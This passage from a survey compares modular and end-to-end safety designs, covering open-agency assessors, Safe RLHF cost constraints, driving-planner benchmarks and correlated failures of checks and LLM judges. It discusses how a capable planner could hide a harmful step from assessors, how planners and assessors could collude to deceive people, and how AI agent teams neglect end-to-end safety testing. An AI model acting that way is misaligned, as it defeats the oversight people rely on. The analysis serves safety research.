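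*Role Architectures*, a follow-up to the open agency model, argues that safety is easier to achieve when a language model has one role, a limited task and a short list of permitted actions. Such a model only has to behave acceptably in that role, whereas making a model behave well in every possible situation seems very hard.

Human reviewers can become a bottleneck. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 83 hours. People therefore have to approve whole plans and leave some details to the system that carries them out. The more details they leave to the system, the less their approval covers. Choosing between two plans also doesn't help much if both contain the same hidden flaw, which is more likely if the same language model wrote them.

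Drexler proposes a way of organizing AI systems but doesn't include an experiment. davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, but wrote in 2024 that this draft was largely out of date. The work continued as Safeguarded AI, a program at ARIA, a British government research agency.

### A separate cost during training

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. A language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both how helpful and how harmful an answer is.

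*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, separates the two. A reward model learns from people's judgments of helpfulness and a cost model from their judgments of harm. The language model then learns to get the highest average reward r while keeping the average cost c at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

average of r − λ·(c − d)

The multiplier λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. Suppose d is 0 and the language model could give either of two answers. The first is more helpful but riskier, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3. The second has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.4, the first scores 3.8 and the second 3.4, so training favors the first. The second scores higher when λ is above 0.5.

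Engineers don't have to choose λ themselves. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take in images, gives this update:

ln λ_new = ln λ + η·λ·J

J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and η sets the step size. If η is 0.1 and J stays at 2, λ rises from 0.40 to 0.43, 0.47 and then 0.52, so after three updates training favors the safer answer. When the average cost falls below the limit, J becomes negative and λ decreases.

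With the weighted sums described earlier, engineers had to decide how many units of progress were worth one unit of danger. Here they set a limit on the average cost, and training finds the weight. But the average can stay within the limit even when one answer is disastrous. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model by today's standards, with three rounds of Safe RLHF. The share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53% to about 2.5%. *BeaverTails* (2023) also found lower harm scores for the same model after this kind of training. Those scores came from a cost model, which is trained to rate harmfulness, so some of the improvement could come from harmful answers that the cost model wrongly rated as harmless.

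Later methods change the constraint or how training enforces it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. To deal with the problem of averages, HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Constraints in training and at run time

After Safe RLHF training, engineers can remove the reward model and the cost model. The language model's weights reflect the constraint, but no separate module checks its answers.

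| Design | What applies the constraint during use | How engineers make it stricter |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's planner | The cost module | Raise the guardrail cost |
| Scientist AI | The predictor and a threshold | Lower α |
| Open agency | Assessors, people and permissions | Remove a permission |
| Safe RLHF | Only the language model's own weights | Lower d and train again |

Applying a constraint during training adds no delay when the model answers, and the model learns to suggest something safer instead of having its first output blocked. The user who asked about the toxin might get useful safety information, whereas LawZero's guardrail would return only a symbol for "no prediction".

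But training can't guarantee that an individual answer will meet the limit. The model met it on average across its training questions, and may not meet it on a new kind of question. Engineers also have no logged rating to help them find out whether the model misjudged a harmful answer or recognized the harm and gave the answer anyway.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost back to run time. Its method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances the two while the model writes its answer, so engineers can change how cautious the system is without retraining the model. The cost is still weighed against reward and does not act as a veto.

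Developers can also combine training with a run-time guardrail. Suppose training reduces harmful answers to one in 1,000, and the guardrail misses one harmful answer in 100. If the two failures are independent, one answer in 100,000 will be harmful and get through. The real rate could be much higher, because the harmful answers that remain after training may be the hardest to recognize.

### Could one general model replace the modules?

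The main objection to all the run-time designs is that a single capable model may outperform a collection of parts and gradually replace them. A model that both plans and judges risk doesn't have to reduce its reasons to a probability or a short report. It also costs less to run than several models that each read the same documents. If a company's agent is already better at spotting risks than the separate assessor, the company has little commercial reason to keep paying for the assessor.

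A related objection is that the planning module may itself be unsafe. To be useful, it has to find plans that people wouldn't think of, and a module that can do this may be capable enough to hide a harmful step in a plan that looks fine to every assessor. Dividing the work would then leave the hardest safety problem inside the planning module.

Defenders of open agencies reply that planners and assessors can be very capable, as long as they don't cooperate to deceive people. Developers can make such cooperation harder by having planners compete, giving assessors no stake in which plan wins, and starting each task without memories of the last one. This is plausible for models that were trained differently. If one language model plays every role under different instructions, the separate permissions still help, but the planner and the assessor may miss the same problems.

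For Scientist AI, the reply depends on whether judging a plan is easier than making one. Sha's safety argument worked because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Some harms are similarly easy to check for, such as a command that deletes the only copy of a file. But to judge whether a change to a hospital's software could cause a wrong dose a month later, the guardrail may need to understand the software about as well as the agent that wrote the change.

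The guardrail would then have to become more capable as agents do, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it can. In their 2026 paper, they say that a good Scientist AI predictor would in principle retain the information a language model uses to predict the next word, so the design shouldn't limit what it can learn. In 2025 they made a stronger claim, that a system explaining the world through many small causal mechanisms could predict as well as a single large network, or better. They have no experiments yet to support either claim, and the success of end-to-end training in driving gives some reason to doubt the second.

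The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies can attach to existing models. Its commercial plans therefore don't require it to beat general models at general tasks. A member of the team told The Logic that LawZero would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought the tool. Knowing that those models were safe, however, would require a way to check them that didn't rely on the models' own judgment.

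## What driving benchmarks and road records show

Advocates of end-to-end learning expect separate modules to make a car drive worse, while advocates of separate modules expect them to make it safer. Researchers can test both claims in simulation by changing only one part of a driving system. So far, these tests fairly clearly support a separate collision check. The effect of modules on overall driving depends on how the rest of the system was trained. Road records cover far more miles, but the companies behind them differ in much more than software design.

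### When rules beat learning

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in nuPlan, a simulator that recreates scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving. In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, the planner drives for 15 seconds while other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the traffic ahead. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, time to collision and keeping to the speed limit, but causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces the score to zero.

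The best learned planner scored 72 with reacting traffic and 73 with recorded traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for staying a safe distance behind the car ahead, scored 77 and 76. Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which scored 92 and 93 and works much like a central decision module. It combines five speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 candidate paths, simulates four seconds of driving along each, and rates them on obeying traffic rules, progress and comfort. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

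Rating several candidates accounted for part of the gain. In tests with reacting traffic, the score fell from 92 to 89 when the candidates did not vary in lane position, and to 88 when they did not vary in speed.

The study also found that predicting a human driver's path is a poor test of driving. A small network that ignored all other road users predicted those paths better than any other planner, but it scored 54 and 50 when it had to drive. When the researchers let a network correct PDM-Closed's whole path to look more human, the planner's driving score fell from 92 to 58. UniAD's distance from the human path, which its developers measured on recordings, is therefore weak evidence of how well it would drive.

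PDM-Closed had several advantages, though. The simulator supplied a detailed map and the positions of all other road users, so the benchmark didn't test perception. The reacting traffic followed IDM, which PDM-Closed also uses. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that this may favor IDM-based planning. PDM-Closed also rates its candidates with a formula close to the benchmark's own. And it can't change lanes, which a real car has to do.

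*Integrating Modular Pipelines with End-to-End Learning* (*Sensors*, 2024) compares a modular driving system that planned its path from a map with a hybrid that used a neural network instead. In the CARLA simulator, the modular system scored 41.6 out of 100 on the easier of two sets of routes, and the hybrid scored 35.4. On the harder set, they scored 1.1 and 1.2, and neither completed a tenth of the distance. The hybrid got around obstacles more often but also hit more oncoming vehicles. Only the modular system had a map, so the scores don't isolate the neural network's effect.

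CARLA's driving score can also hide differences in safety. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway.

### Removing the collision check

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, tested a separate check more directly. Their system runs PDM-Closed alongside a version of the learned planner FlowDrive that includes some hand-written processing. A shared check rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula chooses between the paths that pass. If neither passes, the car brakes at 8 m/s². The researchers removed parts of this system and ran each version on the same 1,118 nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic:

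| Version | At-fault collisions | Runs scoring zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive with its original check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive with the shared check | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

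Removing the check raised the number of collisions from 16 to 40. The proportional effect on avoidable collisions is probably larger, because Le Large and colleagues found that no planner could have avoided ten of the 16. In five of those scenes the car starts in a collision or just before one, and in the other five the recording contains objects that weren't really there or that flicker in and out. If the same ten are among the 40, removing the check raised avoidable collisions from 6 to 30. But the average score changed by only 1.4 points, so two systems with similar scores can differ a lot in safety.

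Adding the second planner didn't reduce collisions further, but it improved driving. PDM-Closed's path failed the check in 0.45% of time steps, FlowDrive's failed in 0.37%, and both failed in the same step in 0.12%. When only one failed, the car could follow the other path instead of braking. On a separate set of 80 unusual scenes, the combination scored 54.1, while FlowDrive alone scored 44.1. In the ten scenes with crashed cars in the way, each planner scored zero alone, but the combination scored 29.8.

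Halving or doubling the weights on progress and time to collision changed the average score by only 0.33 points at most, partly because the check and the hard limits in the scoring formula rule out the most dangerous paths before the weights are applied. An average over 1,118 scenes can also hide large changes in a few of them.

The check is simple and assumes every other vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. It still prevented most of the avoidable collisions, but it received the other vehicles' positions from the simulator, so the test doesn't show how much the check would help if a detector missed a vehicle.

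### Constraints at run time or in the reward

Results on the same benchmark suggest that some learned planners depend heavily on added processing because they learned by imitating human drivers. Two planners trained this way are FlowDrive, which scores 93.0 with reacting traffic but 85.4 without its added processing, and Diffusion Planner, which scores 92.9 with a refinement step but 82.4 by itself. GIGAFLOW, which learned by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic full of copies of itself, scored 93.8 without such processing, only 0.4 points below Mosaic.

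*DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the carmaker Xiaomi, measured how explicit scoring affects DriveRL, another planner trained by reinforcement learning. Like the other nuPlan planners, DriveRL receives the positions of other road users directly. By default, it carries out the action it ranks highest. In a second version, it samples several actions, simulates a few steps of each, and switches from the default only if another action scores better by a set margin. This search raised its average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57.

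Explicit scoring adds eight to ten points to the two imitation-trained planners and about half a point to DriveRL. DriveRL probably gains less because its reward already contains constraints. During training, a collision ends the run with a penalty, and the planner gets the highest reward when it meets six criteria for safety, traffic rules and comfort together. The engineers still had to write those criteria, but they used them to train the planner instead of to check each decision. Safe RLHF similarly uses constraints during training for language models.

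### Adding modules to camera-based systems

Bench2Drive tests perception as well as planning, because a system has to drive 220 routes in the CARLA simulator using its own sensors. Other road users respond to what it does. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) replaced only the planner in three end-to-end systems.

Their replacement, CLAP-AD, learns a path by imitation and then considers a fixed set of speeds along it. Three separate modules estimate whether each speed is safe with respect to other road users, red lights and stop signs. The car may use a speed only if all three estimates are above a threshold, and it brakes if no speed passes. This is a set of constraint modules with hard limits and a fallback, although the modules learn their estimates.

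The training targets come from physics. The red-light module's target depends on how hard the car would have to brake to stop at the line. It is 1 if comfortable braking is enough, falls as the required braking increases, and reaches 0 at the braking limit.

These are the scores with the original planning part and with CLAP-AD. The last row comes from the hardest test in NAVSIM v2, which uses real recordings:

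| System | Test | Original | With CLAP-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Bench2Drive | 45.8 | 74.3 |
| VAD | Bench2Drive | 42.4 | 75.0 |
| TFv6 | Bench2Drive | 94.7 | 92.3 |
| LTFv6 | NAVSIM v2 | 31.9 | 38.0 |

The modules greatly helped the two weak systems and slightly hurt the strongest. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the drivers that each system imitated. UniAD and VAD learned from Think2Drive, a driving program trained by reinforcement learning whose speed at the same point on a route varied by about 3 m/s between runs. TFv6 learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that drove the same way every time. If the examples are inconsistent, rules about safe speeds add information that imitation can't supply. Human drivers are inconsistent too, so the researchers expect real driving to resemble the case of UniAD and VAD. The NAVSIM result fits this expectation, since LTFv6 learned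 from human drivers.

The researchers also tested whether the modules had to be separate. On ten routes, UniAD's original planner scored 45.1. When the researchers trained that planner to rate speeds by the three criteria, its score fell to 40.5. Giving each criterion its own branch of the network, with the same training, raised the score to 59.4. This supports separate modules, but UniAD already scored 56.4 when it predicted its path and timing separately, without any safety ratings. CLAP-AD's further rise to 75.2 came mostly from adding more varied training paths and making the modules look further ahead.

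On NAVSIM, the extra safety made the car slower. In simulated follow-up scenes, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 79.9 to 90.3, while progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8 and one measure of comfort fell from 66.7 to 51.6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much delay people will accept for fewer collisions. In the benchmark's overall score, this tradeoff is set by the weights given to each measure.

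In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze two learned planners and trained nine separate networks to rate the paths those planners proposed. Each network predicts one part of the NAVSIM score, such as collisions, staying on the road or progress, and the benchmark's own formula combines the predictions. On an easier NAVSIM test, this raised the planners' scores from 88.1 to 89.5 for DiffusionDrive and from 89.0 to 89.9 for MeanFuser.

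MeanFuser's gain came from staying on the road and making more progress. Its collision score fell slightly, from 98.6 to 98.3, so adding modules can improve a driving score without making collisions less likely. The new networks were also trained on the simulator's evaluations of many paths, and some of the gain may come from that training. A comparison with a single network trained on the same evaluations would show how much separating the modules contributes.

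### Which designs lead in late 2026

The leading systems don't all use the same design. TFv6 had the highest Bench2Drive score, 94.7, in the October comparison by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, and it has no separate safety modules. SparseDriveV2, which scored 89.2, rates a large set of candidates, but it gets its best results by rating only how closely they resemble expert driving. Hydra-NeXt gained little from adding safety criteria to that kind of rating. TFv6's score isn't clear evidence that learning works better than rules, though, because TFv6 imitates a rule-based program that has access to the true state of the simulation.

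In September 2026, *DriveZero* reported the best NAVSIM results to date. It scored 57.1 on the hard test and 95.3 on the easier one, where human drivers score 94.8. *DriveZero* uses only camera images. It proposes several paths and picks one with a scoring module trained on the benchmark's criteria. Xiaomi trained the vision and driving parts separately before combining them. The total score can't show how much the explicit scoring or the separate training contributes.

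A system can also do well without choosing among candidate paths. *EponaX* (2026) reports a score of 91.9 on the easier test for a model that produces only one path per scene. Both planners that used Li and colleagues' nine networks scored lower, though the systems also differ in other ways.

Small gaps between the leading systems mean little, partly because the measures are flawed. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure mostly recorded how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. NAVSIM is only partly closed-loop because it scores a four-second plan that the system can't revise on the way. Its hard test multiplies the score for each recorded scene by the average score for simulated follow-ups, which is one reason the totals are so low.

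### The road record

Waymo's driverless cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, according to the company's own analysis. Fortune reported this in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. As of November 18, the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

Injury rates don't count dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By November 30, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops,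 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The closure incident alone is not evidence for or against separate modules. The cars could have failed to detect the closure, relied on an outdated map, or recognized the closure and misjudged what to do. The layer that checks their paths could also have approved a bad one. Each failure would need a different repair, and telling them apart would require the cars' logs.

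Tesla's record is harder to interpret because people have supervised much of its driving. In privately owned Teslas with supervised self-driving, the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin started in June 2025 with a few cars, a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and remote staff who could intervene, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. They judge that both Tesla and Waymo performed strongly there.

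A supervised car's crash rate depends on both the software and the driver. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 100,000 miles, and the driver prevents 95% of those crashes. The car would then crash once every 2 million miles, making the software look 20 times as safe as it is. Drivers who trust the system too much might prevent fewer crashes. Researchers can't calculate the software's own crash rate from the road record without knowing what share of crashes drivers prevent.

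### Why the road record can't isolate the design

Even if Tesla removed all human supervision, several other differences would complicate a comparison with Waymo. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's use only cameras. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle as Tesla's. Waymo opens its service area in stages, whereas Tesla's customers choose their own routes. Reporting rules also differ, so a minor crash that appears in one company's record may be missing from the other's.

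Differences in routes alone can produce a large gap in crash rates. Suppose two identical systems each have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one per million on freeways. If the first drives 90% of its miles in cities, its overall rate is 3.7 per million. If the second drives 10% of its miles there, its rate is 1.3, which makes it look almost three times as safe.

Waymo tried to account for such differences when it compared its service with human drivers, and the results are good evidence that the whole service is safer than those drivers. But the comparison doesn't test Waymo's architecture against another one. Waymo also trains its modules together and adds a separate layer to check their paths, so we can't tell from its record whether the joint training, the checking layer, the sensors or the choice of roads matters most.

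### Experiments that would settle it

Researchers could test whether readable interfaces reduce performance by training four versions of the same network, with or without readable interfaces and with the parts trained separately or together. All four would need the same recordings, labels, sensors, number of weights and computing time. Without the same labels, the readable versions might perform better only because they learned from more information. The versions without readable interfaces could learn from the labels by producing labeled objects as a side output that the planner never receives.

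To measure what a safety layer adds, researchers should test the same planner with the layer on and off. Mosaic comes close to this test, but its simulator supplies the positions of other vehicles. The same test with cameras would include cases where the planner and the layer both miss something. Researchers should count collisions, needless braking and delay separately, and shouldn't score the car with the formula the layer uses to check it.

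*Seeing Is Not Steering* (November 2026), a study of driving planners that reason in writing, offers a method for comparing the two designs. The researchers changed one condition at a time, estimated uncertainty by comparing results on the same scenes, and fixed the rules for their main analyses in advance. However, they used NAVSIM, which is not a full closed-loop test, so a comparison of architectures would still need one. Kapse lists the lack of standard benchmarks for such comparisons as one of the field's unsolved problems.

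The operator of a large fleet could run the experiment on real roads by randomly assigning each car one of two versions of a safety layer. If the older version had one injury crash per million miles and the newer one had half as many, each version would have to drive about 47 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo's cars have covered several times that distance. If the newer version prevented only a tenth of the crashes, each version would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles.

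## Whether separate modules fail independently

Suppose two checks, A and B, look for obstacles on every path a car's planner proposes, and either can veto it. Each misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same path for one in a million dangerous paths. But if B also misses a tenth of the paths that A misses, both miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. Testing each check by itself would give the same results in both cases.

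Most of the safety case for layers depends on which of those two numbers is more accurate. The factor c in the bound by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would be 100 here instead of their 1.1.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint rate in terms of the two miss rates and the correlation ρ between the misses:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

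In the example, ρ is only about 0.1. A correlation that small matters little when checks fail often. If two checks each missed 30% of dangerous paths, this correlation would raise the share that both miss from 9% to 11.1%. But when checks rarely fail, the same correlation accounts for almost all the joint failures.

Two checks can't both miss a danger more often than the better check misses one alone, so adding a check with a veto never makes a missed danger more likely. At worst, the added check catches no new dangers and only adds overhead and false alarms.

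### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and all were told not to discuss the project with each other.

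Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 127 would be expected if failures were independent, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, whereas fewer than one would be expected. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

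One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

Some of these failures came from the same mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of those cases. But many came from different mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, because certain inputs were hard to handle correctly in several ways. Engineers therefore can't show that two modules fail independently just by confirming that they share no code.

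Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have failed about once.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the experiment used a casual programming process, too little testing and too small a problem. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

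Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They add that the six-program study did not test independence, because it counted identical faults rather than joint failures. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The most persuasive part of the reply is a replication in which a NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

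Another objection was that two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong answers, so the system can at least detect a disagreement. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of a missile defense, but some systems can stop safely. For example, when the two programs controlling Swedish railway signals disagreed, the signals turned red. Detecting disagreement doesn't help with a yes-or-no check for obstacles, because two checks that miss the same obstacle give the same wrong answer, "clear".

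Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

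The agents wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, but changing the language did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. Since there were only 429 such inputs in total, at least 416 of them caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for the shared failures they found.

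### Wrong answers that language models share

If one language model proposes a plan and another assesses it, the assessment is most useful when the planner is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

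Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong options look plausible, which would lead even models with little else in common to choose them. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their companies and designs differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure of agreement that excludes what the models' accuracy alone would produce. They also found that models used as judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias remained after they controlled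 for accuracy, but they note that they haven't shown similarity causes it.

Joint failures can become less common even as the correlation between models' errors rises, because better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models each go from a 30% error rate with a correlation of 0.3 to a 10% error rate with a correlation of 0.6. Their joint error rate falls from 15.3% to 6.4%. However, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes rises from 51% to 64%, so each model becomes a less effective check on the other's remaining errors.

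Studies from 2026 measured what this does to larger groups. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

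Averages over pairs can also hide how often all the checks fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10 in 1,000 dangerous paths, and each pair shares two misses. The pairwise figures are the same whether all three checks miss the same two paths or each pair shares a different two, but in the second case no path gets past all three.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures the effect in 67 models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while estimates from the pairwise correlations gave 2.1% to 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

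Overlapping errors also affect voting and vetoes differently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If any model could veto an answer, few wrong answers would get through, but models that were wrong would also veto many right answers.

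### What the modules have in common

Modules in a car can share more than a specification. Suppose checks A and B both read a list of objects from the same detector, which leaves out one dangerous obstacle in 10,000. Each check also makes independent mistakes in one case in 100,000. Both checks together then miss almost exactly one obstacle in 10,000, and a third check that reads the same list would barely change that rate. Giving B its own detector helps less if both detectors use the same camera, since glare can blind it. Using radar for B's detector would avoid the glare problem, but both detectors could still miss an overturned truck if they learned from recordings that contain none.

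Modules that look separate may not fail independently if they share a base model. The World Decoder, the part of Waymo's main model that proposes trajectories, also produces signals for validating them. Waymo calls its validation layer separate, but the layer's independence depends on how much it relies on those signals.

Suppose the World Decoder wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and proposes a path across the cyclist's route. A validation layer that uses the same prediction would probably approve the path. One that calculates the cyclist's possible movements from its own sensor data could reject it. Waymo doesn't describe the layer in enough detail to tell which design is closer to its own. A large shared model may also perceive the road better than a small separate one, so sharing could reduce how often both modules miss the same hazard, even though their misses are more correlated.

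Waymo uses one foundation model to build its driver, the simulator that tests it and the critic that looks for bad driving. The simulator and the critic could therefore miss the same problems the driver misses, and so could Tesla's simulator. Waymo also learns from its cars' real drives, which can reveal problems that the simulator leaves out.

Every module's warning also has to pass through the central decision module. Suppose the checks jointly miss one dangerous path in a million, but the decision module mishandles one correct warning in 100,000, for example because it reads an outdated vote or reverses the sign of a penalty. About 11 dangerous paths in a million would then get through, and perfect checks would only reduce that to 10. The decision module is a single point of failure, as an end-to-end model is, and adding constraint modules doesn't change that.

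Engineers can make the decision module simple enough to verify, or let a separate device enforce the vetoes after it. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Something still had to compare the outputs, but a comparison is much easier to verify than a flight controller. (A verified program can still follow a specification that is wrong.)

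### Agents that leave the checking to others

Multiplying failure rates also assumes that a module works as well in a group as it does alone. That is true of a fixed formula for clearance but may not be true of a language model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine on the same programming tasks. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

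In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. With two other Claude models the gap was about 35 points, and with two weaker ones it was 5 points or less.

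The teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. An agent that had written one part of the program often treated a failure elsewhere as outside its task. Averaged over the models, the gap was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller, and the three behaviors explained less of them. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

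Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. For systems like Drexler's open agencies, this suggests making one assessor responsible for the complete plan, as well as having several assess its parts. But the study tested only Claude models and used a single model in each team, so it can't show whether teams that mix models would do better.

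### Choosing checks that differ

Engineers can try to make failures less correlated by choosing modules that differ. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the instructions.

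However, the fact that two models come from different companies is only weak evidence that they fail independently. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

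Much of the overlap would have occurred by chance because those models made many mistakes. For checks that each miss one case in 1,000, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses by about 28%, but they would still be about 260 times as common as they would be if the checks failed independently.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, choose models by compressing pairs of their answers to the same prompts. If two models' answers compress well together, they probably produce text in similar ways. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the researchers tested it on questions with fixed answers and leave agents that use tools to future work.

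A check that uses a different source of information may help more, even if it is worse by itself. Check B misses one dangerous path in 1,000 overall, but it misses a tenth of those that A misses. Suppose engineers replace B with a crude radar check that misses one in 20, independently of A. The rate at which both checks miss a dangerous path falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, although the radar check misses 50 times as many paths as B overall. A drawback is that the radar check might also make the car brake for drain covers.

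### Measuring failures together

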